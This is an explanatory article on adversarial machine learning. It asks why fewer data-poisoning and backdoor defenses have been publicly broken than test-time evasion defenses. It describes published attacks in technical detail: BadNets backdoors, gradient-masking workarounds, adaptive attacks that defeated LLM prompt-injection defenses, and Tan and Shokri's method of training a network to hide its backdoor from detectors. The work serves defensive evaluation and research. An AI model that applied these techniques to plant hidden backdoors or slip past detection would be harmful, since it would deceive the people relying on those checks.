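# Why fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken than test-time adversarial defenses

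## Evasion, poisoning and what counts as a broken defense

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort inputs into categories. For instance, a training algorithm can adjust a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on thousands of pictures of road signs, and the finished model can then label new pictures. Adversarial machine learning is the study of what happens when someone tries to make those answers wrong. An evasion attack alters an input at test time, after training is over, to make the finished model err. A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves.

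Researchers have proposed many defenses against both evasion and poisoning. Between 2017 and 2020, a few papers broke about thirty published evasion defenses. Far fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken. They may be better, or fewer people may have tried to break them. Attempts may also take more resources, or people who succeeded may not have published their results. A precise definition of "broken" helps distinguish these explanations.

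### Two stickers on a stop sign

Road signs are the standard example of both attacks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an evasion attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a sign classifier to misread them. The researchers had searched for a pattern of stickers that would cause this error in a classifier nobody had tampered with.

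The altered input is called an adversarial example. In most research the alteration is digital and tiny. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition. For a classifier f and a natural input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ such that the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. Attackers usually find one by computing which small change to the pixels would most increase the model's loss (a number measuring how wrong its answer is), taking a step in that direction, and pulling the image back if it is too far from the original. They repeat these steps, perhaps a thousand times.

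Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, went after the training data instead. They started from a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, made copies of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note pasted on, labeled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign detector on the mixture. On ordinary images the detector was nearly as good as an honest one, with an average accuracy of 89.3% against 90.0%. Given a stop sign with the yellow square, it answered "speed limit" 90.3% of the time. That second figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network read the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

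Evasion and poisoning attacks are easy to confuse because both can end with a sticker on a stop sign. An evasion attacker has to search for a pattern that a cleanly trained network misclassifies, and can use only the patterns that the search finds. A poisoner can choose any sticker, because the poisoned training data teaches the network to misclassify signs that carry it.

### Three kinds of poisoning

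BadNets is a backdoor attack, in which the bad behavior appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, here the yellow square. A backdoor attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the test input.

Targeted poisoning doesn't use a trigger. The attacker wants the model to misclassify particular test inputs, such as one specific stop sign, without changing those inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes one method, called feature collision, that works when the victim is fine-tuning an existing network. The attacker slightly changes a picture of a speed-limit sign until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches its representation of the target stop sign. The changed picture still looks like a speed-limit sign, so a human labeler will label it as one. After fine-tuning, the model tends to give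 the target stop sign that label too. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every label in the training set is correct.

Indiscriminate poisoning is a cruder attack that makes the model worse in general by adding examples that move the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit" to the wrong place for everyone. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary accuracy monitoring will usually reveal it. Judging by the 89.3% above, the same monitoring reveals very little about a backdoor.

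### What defenders do about it

Poisoning defenses fall into a few families. Some remove outliers from the training data before training, on the theory that poisoned examples must look different from the rest to have any effect. Robust training changes the training procedure so that a few bad examples cannot sway the result, for instance by training many models on separate slices of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Other defenses inspect the trained model for signs of a backdoor and repair it by pruning or retraining. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign many different images to one class; if such a pattern exists, it is probably close to the attacker's trigger. Still other defenses filter test inputs, for example by overlaying other images on an input and checking whether the model's prediction stays suspiciously constant.

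These families differ in what the defender needs to have. For example, someone who downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 60% of the defenses they looked at work on the model after training, about a third work during training, and under 5% work only before training. An attack that gets past an outlier filter may be irrelevant to a method that prunes neurons, so someone trying to break poisoning defenses faces several different problems.

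### Static and adaptive attacks

No defense stops every attack. An attacker who can rewrite the model's weights, for example, doesn't need to alter its inputs. So a defense comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing evasion defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense, because a defense without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

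An evasion threat model can consist of just two assumptions, that the attacker knows the whole model and that they can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. A poisoning threat model must specify more. It has to cover how much of the training data the attacker controls and whether they can change labels. It also has to cover whether they know the rest of the data, the architecture, the training algorithm, or (for targeted poisoning) the exact picture the model will see later. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a defense paper, makes fairly typical assumptions. Its attacker has all the clean data and knows the architecture, but cannot interfere with training once the poisoned dataset is released.

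Within a threat model, researchers can test a defense with a static or an adaptive attack. A static attack is an existing attack run unchanged against a new defense. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Assuming that the attacker knows this is a long-standing, standard practice in computer security. It follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret.

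The reason to insist on adaptive attacks is mathematical more than cultural. Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of robustness to evasion like this:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

Here D measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original x, ε is the attacker's budget, and L is the loss. The average over natural inputs is harmless. The maximum is the hard part, since it ranges over every change the attacker could make and is usually intractable to compute. What evaluators do in practice is run some attack and record the damage. That gives a lower bound on the worst case. It gives no upper bound whatever, so when an attack fails, either the defense is good or the attack was bad, and the number alone does not distinguish them. Random testing is worse still: if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials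 have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. (Poisoning has the same structure, with the maximum running over poisoned training sets, except that somebody has to train a model on each candidate set before they can score it.)

A static attack gives an especially weak lower bound because its designers tuned it against older defenses, and a new defense may only stop that particular attack from working. The classic example is gradient masking, where a defense scrambles the signal an attacker uses to decide how to change the pixels. The standard attack then fails, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the masking can find them another way, for instance by querying the model and observing its outputs.

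Attacks that adapt to a defense can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defenses for language models, including Spotlighting, which is meant to stop hidden instructions in a document from hijacking the model. Success rates were as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed set of attacks, but rose above 95% on the same benchmark with a search that kept revising its attack text according to what worked. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

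Static attacks do sometimes succeed. Abad and colleagues found that plain BadNets poisoning still worked 93.8% of the time against one defense that clusters the training data, and a simple attack that succeeds still counts. But a published defense has normally passed the standard attacks already, since one that failed them would not normally be published. Exposing any remaining worst-case weakness therefore generally takes an adaptive attack.

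An adaptive poisoning attack might look like the one that *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* uses to try to defeat its own defense. The defense gives the network a side branch that is supposed to absorb the backdoor early in training, leaving the main branch clean. To make the backdoor more likely to end up in the main branch, the attack uses poisoned examples designed to be learned slowly, a feature that an off-the-shelf attack would not need.

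### Breaks, and things that resemble breaks

A public break is a published result showing that a defense fails under the threat model its authors claimed it could withstand. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to be robust to changes of size at most 1.5, measured by Euclidean distance. Fooling it with changes that are small by a different measure is a useful result, and may show that the defense has little practical worth, but it "is not a break of the defense", because the claim didn't cover those changes. A defense can also be broken without failing completely. Tramèr and colleagues were satisfied with reducing a model's accuracy substantially below the reported figure, even if it stayed above zero.

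Many poisoning papers make a weaker claim, that a new attack evades existing defenses, after testing it against a few well-known ones. The survey by Cinà and colleagues summarizes several backdoor papers in roughly this way, as attacks that "can better counter existing defenses". Some of these results may well be breaks, but evasion alone does not establish one. For example, WaNet is an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and the survey lists it among attacks in which the attacker trains the model. If a defense is claimed to work only against attackers who slip bad examples into someone else's training set, getting WaNet past it does not refute that claim. Likewise, a trigger that covers the whole image does not refute a defense proposed for small patches.

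The survey does count an attack by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues as breaking defenses. Those defenses filtered outliers, so the attackers placed their poisoned points close together, where they would no longer look like outliers. The attack starts from how a particular defense works and targets what that defense relies on. The distinction is not always so clear in practice, and someone counting generously will find more broken poisoning defenses than someone counting strictly.

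### Why the count alone settles nothing

Suppose everyone agreed on the strict count. It would still be the product of four things:

breaks = N × t × f × p

N is the number of defenses published, t is the share of them that people other than the authors have seriously tested, f is the share of the tested ones that fail, and p is the share of those failures that anyone publishes. The equation is true by definition. It is useful because we observe the left side and have a rough idea of N, while people's opinions are about t, f and p.

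The condition "other than the authors" matters because it is hard to attack your own work as if you wanted it to fail. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the evasion defenses they examined, although almost all had come with adaptive tests by their own authors. Abad and colleagues report that about 58% of the backdoor defenses they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, but this does not show that t is already large.

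Now some invented numbers. Let there be 180 defenses, and let every failure reach print, so p = 1.

| | Share tested (t) | Share of tested that fail (f) | Tested | Public breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flimsy defenses, few tests | 0.05 | 0.9 | 9 | about 8 |
| Sturdy defenses, many tests | 0.5 | 0.09 | 90 | about 8 |

The public record contains about eight breaks in either case. But if the untested defenses resemble the tested ones, about 160 of the 180 would fail in the first case and about 16 in the second. Someone choosing a defense would want to know which case applies, but can't work it out from the number of published breaks. Selective publication can also produce the same number. If researchers test half the defenses, find that 90% of those fail, and publish one failure in ten, the record again contains about eight breaks.

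Each proposed explanation for the scarcity of broken poisoning defenses implies that one of these factors is small. If there were few defenses to attack, N would be small. If attacks take a lot of resources to run, or nobody is willing to re-test the whole field at once, t is lower. Sturdier defenses lower f. So does a strict view of what a poisoner may know, since an attack that relied on too much knowledge no longer counts as showing a failure. If journals and conferences have little interest in another broken defense, p falls, and t probably does too, because people who don't expect to publish are less likely to start.

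We can also observe f only for defenses that somebody chose to test. Testers may choose famous defenses, or ones that look weak. Tramèr and colleagues limited this bias by choosing thirteen defenses from major conferences for the variety of their ideas, and by reporting results for every defense they initially picked. Without rules like these, a high failure rate among tested defenses could mostly reflect how the testers chose them.

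A record of the tests that defenses survived would distinguish the two rows of the table, because it would list one survivor in the first case and about 82 in the second. But a failed attack makes a weak paper, so many of those 82 results might never be published.

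## How the evasion defenses of 2017 to 2020 were broken

For evasion, researchers have a fairly good idea of how often a tested defense fails, because three teams attacked published defenses in batches and reported every result. Between 2017 and 2020, they examined 32 defenses and broke 30 at least partly. Nicholas Carlini belonged to all three teams.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make a network classify adversarial examples correctly, and most had failed. Several groups then tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacked ten of these detectors. They came from the first seven papers to propose detectors, so they were not chosen for being weak.

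"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods" (2017) covers ten detectors and three kinds of attacker. One attacker doesn't know that there is a detector. Another knows everything about it, including its trained parameters. The third knows the detector's type and how it was trained, but has to train a substitute on other data and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Many of the original tests had used weak attacks.

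An attacker who knows the detector can build it into the search. The basic attack solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where the first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x, the function ℓ falls as the network leans toward the class the attacker wants, and the constant c balances the two. To get past a detector as well, the attacker needs an ℓ that also falls as the detector becomes less suspicious. One detector was itself a neural network. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class, "caught", whose score beat all the others exactly when the detector fired. Then they ran the ordinary attack on the merged function. The detector had caught 98% of the altered handwritten digits made by an attacker who was unaware of it. Against the merged function the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image rose only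 from 2.05 to 2.31 in Euclidean distance.

Another detector relied on the fact that adversarial digits varied in directions where natural digits hardly vary. This difference arose because the digits in the standard MNIST collection sit inside a black border, and the attacks had left faint marks on it. CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, has no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between its adversarial and natural images.

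The best of the ten detectors, and the only one Carlini and Wagner called "not completely broken", ran the network 30 times with random neurons switched off and flagged any input whose answers varied too much. The merging trick failed here, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found that the scale of the detector's score left no workable value of c. So they dropped the merged function, sampled several versions of the network with different neurons off, and searched for one image that fooled all of them. That worked 98% of the time. The changes to the images had to be bigger, about five times bigger on the color photographs, but they were still too small to see.

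If they had stopped after the first attempt, this detector would have gone down as the survivor of an adaptive attack by two experts.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, chose their targets by an even simpler rule. They took the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against an attacker with full access to the model and offered no mathematical proof of it. There were nine. (The authors of one of these, a method for characterizing adversarial examples, said that they had not intended it as a defense, so a strict count of breaks might leave it out.)

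The standard evasion attack depends on the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the model's loss. Seven of the nine defenses relied on making the gradient less useful to attackers. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. They found three types and a different way to get around each.

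Shattered gradients occur when the defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. To get around this, the attacker runs the real defense forward to get the model's answer, but substitutes a differentiable function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient backward.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, so that a gradient computed for one choice is misleading for the next. Here the attacker averages. If t is a random transformation of the input, the gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient,

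∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

and the average over a modest number of draws is a decent estimate of it. Ten draws per step were enough against one defense that randomly silenced neurons.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when the defense runs a long loop, such as repeatedly adjusting an image to make it look more natural before classifying it. Over so many steps, the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large. The attacker can avoid the loop by reparameterization, which means writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

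Chuan Guo and colleagues had studied transforming images before classifying them. One of their transformations, the easiest to use as a worked example, rounds brightness to a smaller number of levels. If g is the rounding step and f is the ordinary classifier, the defended model computes f(g(x)). Suppose g allows eight levels from 0 to 1, spaced 1/7 apart (these numbers are invented).

1. A pixel has brightness 0.63. The nearest level is 4/7, so g turns it into 0.571.
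2. The attacker tries to find out what a slightly brighter pixel would do. But 0.631 also rounds to 0.571, so the output doesn't move and the gradient is exactly zero. The same goes for almost every other pixel, and the standard attack goes nowhere.
3. However, g(x) is always close to x. It has to be, or the classifier would stop recognizing the pictures. So on the backward pass the attacker pretends that g does nothing, and uses the gradient of f at the rounded image.
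4. Say this gradient suggests brightening the pixel. The attacker moves it up by 0.005 at a time, to 0.635, 0.640 and 0.645. The moves to 0.635 and 0.640 change nothing. At 0.645 the pixel has crossed the midpoint between two levels, and g now turns it into 0.714.
5. The attacker does this for all the pixels at once and repeats, always running the real g forward, so that the score is always the defended model's true score.

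Each individual gradient is slightly wrong, which mostly means that the attack needs more steps. (In this example the rounding even helps the attacker, since a change of 0.015 to the pixel became a change of 0.143 by the time it reached the classifier.)

Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations were also random. One rebuilt the image using patches from clean images. Guo's team reported accuracy above 60% under their strongest attack, and attributed much of this to the attacker not seeing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues combined the stand-in with averaging over the random choices, and reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation limit Guo's team considered. Their attack also always produced a wrong class chosen in advance.

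Six of the seven defenses were broken completely. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed randomly resizing and padding images, and dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over those choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The exception, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can itself produce adversarial examples, which would defeat a version of the defense that always found the nearest image. The actual search is imperfect, and its errors interfered with their attack, so their best attempt worked only 45% of the time.

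The two defenses that held were adversarial training and a variant of it. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting images. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had done this on CIFAR-10, and their network still classified 47% of test images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. This accuracy was modest, but it did not contradict their claims. Another team had added a special encoding of the pixels to adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at the same limit. The new attack reduced this to 30%, so the encoding had made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

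Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, and another is that an attacker who may change the image without limit still sometimes fails. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in a defense that adds noise inside the network and had passed the checklist. In one comparison, the defense raised accuracy under the standard attack from 65.4% to 70.3%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 62.7%, lower than without the defense.

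### Thirteen defenses that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all researchers who proposed evasion defenses were trying to break them before publishing. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke that year are therefore a harder test than the earlier batches. The 2018 team had needed new techniques, but in 2020 the existing ones were enough, and the difficulty was in choosing the right objective for each attack. Many researchers had tested their defense with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, without working out what the attack's objective should be for the new defense.

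One of the thirteen, called The Odds Are Odd, detects adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and watching the network's scores for each class. Its designers assumed that noise barely moves the scores of a natural image but shifts those of an adversarial one. Write z(x)ᵢ for the score of class i, y for the predicted class and δ for the noise. The detector raises an alarm if, for any other class i, the sum of these two terms is too large:

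s₁ = E[z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ]

s₂ = z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ

The term s₁ is large when noise easily changes the network's answer, and s₂ is large when the network is very confident about the image without noise. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops at the border between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer, so a large s₁ reveals it. The usual attack, which maximizes the loss, produces abnormally confident mistakes, so a large s₂ reveals it.

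The designers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged the usual attack over the noise, the method used in 2018 against randomized defenses. This lowers s₁ but doesn't prevent the overconfidence, and the detector still caught most of the resulting images. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered x until its scores matched that image's scores. A picture of a cat then gets the scores of an ordinary picture of a dog, so its confidence looks normal. The designers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks, but the detector caught only 17% of these images, and none once the team also averaged over the noise. At that point it flagged natural images more often than adversarial ones.

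The other case is harder to blame on carelessness. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses an ordinary classifier and one adversarially trained detector for each class. The classifier predicts a class, and the detector for that class has to confirm the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues thought the paper seemed to do everything right, and they initially expected the defense to withstand attack.

The original evaluation of the defense used a weak attack. It first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But the defense uses only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts. If the classifier mistook a cat for a truck, the attack might use the rest of its small allowance of pixel changes on the ship detector, which would not affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing the wrong class in advance. They pushed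 the classifier toward "truck", then raised the truck detector's score, repeated this for every other wrong class, and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of natural images, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

Some of the oversights were more mundane. One paper reported 48% accuracy under attack for a defense built from several deliberately different networks, but ran its main attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, and running for 250 steps cut it to 10%. More repetitions and a second type of attack cut it to zero. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defenses were attacked replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed that the attacks worked.

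*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), a blog post from the same month, is gloomier than the paper. Ten of the thirteen defense papers had included a real attempt at an adaptive attack, which was progress. But Carlini thought the defenses were failing in basically the same way as in 2018, often by making gradients hard to follow, while their authors argued at length that they weren't doing this. That diagnosis doesn't fit the asymmetrical defense, which showed no sign of masked gradients. Instead, its authors had given their attack the wrong goal.

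According to the post, each of the three main machine-learning conferences had recently received 50 to 100 submissions proposing evasion defenses. So even for evasion, these teams tested a small fraction of the defenses researchers were producing. The public record looks damning because almost every defense they tested failed, and because in 2017 and 2018 they tested whole batches instead of picking out weak ones.

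### What let small teams break thirty defenses

The three teams had two, three and four members, and the team of four spent about two months on the thirteen defenses it examined. Several features of the problem made that pace possible.

An evasion attacker's most basic advantage is working on a finished network. Each step of a gradient attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the 2018 team used between 100 and 10,000 steps per attack. When an idea failed, they could change the loss function and try again on the same network, whereas a poisoning attacker generally has to train a new model to see whether an attempt worked. Training was an obstacle for Tramèr and colleagues in one case. One version of ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, would have taken about ten years of processor time to train. They couldn't get a trained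 copy from its developers, so they did not attack it.

Gradients were also easier to recover than the defenders had hoped. The defenses nearly always added rounding, noise or a loop in front of an ordinary differentiable network, so the attacker needed only an approximate gradient through the added step.

Six of the nine defenses in the 2018 batch also used the same limit on perturbations, 0.031 per pixel, which is about 8 of the 255 steps of brightness in a normal image file. A claim such as "47% accuracy at 0.031" is specific enough that anyone who finds a stronger attack can refute it with a single number. In *Position*, an essay on the state of adversarial machine learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the field's early problems as having a clear goal for the attacker, simple limits, and accuracy on a test set as the measure of success.

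Access to code improved from one batch to the next.

| Batch | Defenses examined | Code available for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 3 | 9 broken, 1 "not completely" |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 4 | 6 broken, 1 partly, 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | accuracy or detection well below the claims for all 13 |

Having a defense's code made attacks easier but was not essential, since Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven detectors from their descriptions and broke them. Code also settles disputes, because when a team attacks its own reconstruction, the defense's designers can always reply that the reconstruction was faulty.

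### A standard test, and where robustness stands in 2026

Breaking defenses by hand doesn't scale to hundreds of submissions. Part of the work can be automated, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) does this with AutoAttack, a tool that runs four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune.

Two of them are improved versions of the standard gradient attack. The old version took steps of a fixed size, and a badly chosen size could make a weak defense look strong. The new ones start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and restart from the best point found so far. They differ in their loss function. The usual loss has a gradient of almost zero when the network is extremely confident, and a computer may round that to exactly zero. A defender can cause this by accident, merely by training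 a network whose scores are all very large. So Croce and Hein introduced an alternative,

−(zᵧ − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

where y is the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves this ratio unchanged, just as it leaves the network's decisions unchanged. The remaining two attacks work differently. One looks for the nearest adversarial example, and the other makes up to 5,000 random changes and watches the output, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

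Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They counted several of these as broken defenses, so thirty is a low estimate of the total.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defense, but it misses some flaws. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues argued that such gaps are unavoidable, because for any fixed attack someone can build a bad defense that happens to stop it.

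*RobustBench* (2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. It excludes some kinds of defense that only make gradient attacks fail, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved. Readers can therefore see when a hand-built attack has done better than AutoAttack. Unlike a series of papers about breaks, the leaderboard also keeps a public record of the defenses that hold up.

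*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's entries, which included 98 models for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, almost exactly the limit of the 2018 batch. The best model classified 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, up from 47% for adversarial training in 2018. None of the 98 models dates from after 2024, so either progress or submissions have slowed.

That is a real improvement, but on a small problem. Rando and colleagues still call robustness to such perturbations "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. The best model on the list classifies 93.6% of the images correctly when nobody attacks it, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. AutoAttack makes the defended model misclassify about 18 more images in every hundred while changing no pixel's brightness by more than 3%.

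## Which poisoning defenses have been broken, and out of how many

Three papers together attacked 32 evasion defenses, but no similar group of papers exists for poisoning. Broken poisoning defenses are instead reported in separate papers, usually a few at a time. Cinà and colleagues list some of them in their survey, where they credit four papers with adaptive attacks that broke poisoning defenses. Those four papers cover eight defenses in total, compared with about thirty for evasion.

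### The eight breaks in the survey

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attacked filters that remove outliers from training data. The other three papers concern backdoors. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) trained a network to hide its backdoor. Lin and colleagues (2020) made poisoned images by mixing features of two ordinary classes, and Tang and colleagues (2021) added images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels.

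| Attack | Defenses broken, by the survey's count |
|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | two outlier filters |
| Tan and Shokri | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, Neural Cleanse |
| Lin and colleagues | ABS, Neural Cleanse |
| Tang and colleagues | Activation Clustering, SentiNet, STRIP, Neural Cleanse |

These eleven entries cover only eight defenses, because Neural Cleanse appears three times and Activation Clustering twice. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures train a model on the suspect data, then look for examples that the model represents differently from the rest of their class. Neural Cleanse and ABS reconstruct triggers. STRIP and SentiNet filter test inputs. STRIP overlays other images on the input, while SentiNet finds and masks the part of the input that determines the model's output.

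Seven of the eight broken defenses are among the 70 or more that Cinà and colleagues classify, so their survey records breaks for roughly a tenth of its list. The eighth comes from work on network traffic. The survey records no breaks for defenses against targeted poisoning. Cinà and colleagues complain that adaptive attackers keep breaking the same defenses, and the table supports this.

### Poison that does not look like an outlier

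Koh and colleagues attacked five filters, using linear classifiers with two classes. All five filters assume that harmful examples look unusual. One drops the points farthest from the average of their class, and a variant called the slab defense measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages. A third drops points that a model trained on all the data fits badly, and a fourth drops points that extend far outside the few directions in which most of the data varies. The last drops points far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

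The nearest-neighbor filter has an obvious weakness, since the attacker supplies some of the neighbors. If the attacker places six identical poisoned points anywhere, each has five neighbors at distance zero, so the filter rates them as the most normal points in the dataset. Repeating points this way need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that against a two-class support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, two distinct points repeated many times can do as much damage as any more spread-out attack.

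Class averages are harder to manipulate, because a small amount of poison can't move them far. Here the attackers built the filter into their search instead. Let D_c be the clean data, D_p the poisoned points, and F the set of points that the filter lets through. The attacker solves

maximize L(θ̂; D_test), subject to D_p ⊂ F and |D_p| = ε|D_c|

where θ̂ is the model the defender ends up training on the filtered data, L is its error on the test data, and ε is the attacker's budget. Any solution gets past the filter by construction. The problem is a bilevel optimization, which means that the attacker scores each candidate set of poison by working out what model the defender would train on it. One of the team's shortcuts was to begin at the other end. They picked a bad model that still fitted the training data well, then solved for poisoned points that would lead training to it.

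With 3% poisoned data and the filters in place, the attacks raised the error of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%. On IMDB movie reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks the team tried got past the filters, so a static evaluation would have passed all five.

Cinà and colleagues count this as two breaks, presumably because they count the papers that proposed the filters. Counting the filters separately gives five. Steinhardt had proposed the slab defense himself in 2017, so he was partly breaking his own work.

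### A network trained to hide its backdoor

Tan and Shokri attacked a different assumption, that a backdoored network's internal representations of poisoned and ordinary images differ. Such a network classifies an ordinary truck as a truck because of features such as its wheels, but classifies a cat with a trigger as a truck because of the trigger. Its representations of the two images should therefore differ, and for simple backdoors they do. Activation Clustering uses this difference to sort the representations into two groups. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which they vary most and discards the examples that lie farthest along it.

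An attacker who trains the network can remove the difference. Tan and Shokri added a second network, the discriminator, whose job was to tell from the internal representation alone whether an input carried the trigger. They then trained the main network to minimize

L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

L is the ordinary loss, H(x) is the internal representation of input x, D is the discriminator's output, and B(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. L_D measures the discriminator's error, so subtracting it trains the main network to increase that error. The constant λ sets the weight of this term. Both networks train together until little in H(x) helps the discriminator detect the trigger.

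The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, Spectral Signatures removed all but 54 of 2,241 poisoned images when the backdoor was plain, and the trigger worked 1.5% of the time on a model retrained on the remaining data. When the backdoor was disguised, the defense missed 1,050 of them, and the trigger worked 97.3% of the time after retraining. With Activation Clustering, the trigger worked 1.9% of the time for the plain backdoor and 96.2% for the disguised one. The disguised backdoor's success rate was somewhat lower on other combinations of network and dataset, but never below 74%.

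Breaking Neural Cleanse took a more specific attack. After reconstructing a trigger, the defense can repair the model by deleting the neurons whose average activity changes most when the trigger is present. Tan and Shokri scaled down the activity of the backdoor's neurons by a factor of 100,000 without changing the network's behavior, so the repair procedure deleted neurons outside the backdoor first. On German traffic signs, deleting neurons had removed a plain backdoor and lowered accuracy by about eight points. With the scaled version, accuracy collapsed and the backdoor remained.

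A strict counter would have objections to all three. As with WaNet, the attacker has more control than two of the defenses allow for: Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures clean a dataset for a defender who trains the model, whereas Tan and Shokri let the attacker train it. Neural Cleanse works on finished models, which may well come from a stranger, so an attacker who controls training is fair there. But the experiment assumed that Neural Cleanse had already found the true trigger, and attacked only the repair. A defender who simply threw the model away at that point would have been safe. (In two of the four settings the repair had also failed against the plain backdoor, so Tan and Shokri left those settings out.)

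### The same filters, beaten with data alone

The objection about who trains the model went unanswered for three years. Then Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, beat Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures with an attacker who controls only a small part of the training set. They also beat SCAn and SPECTRE, two newer defenses from the same family, whose designers had reported catching nearly all the poison from a wide range of attacks.

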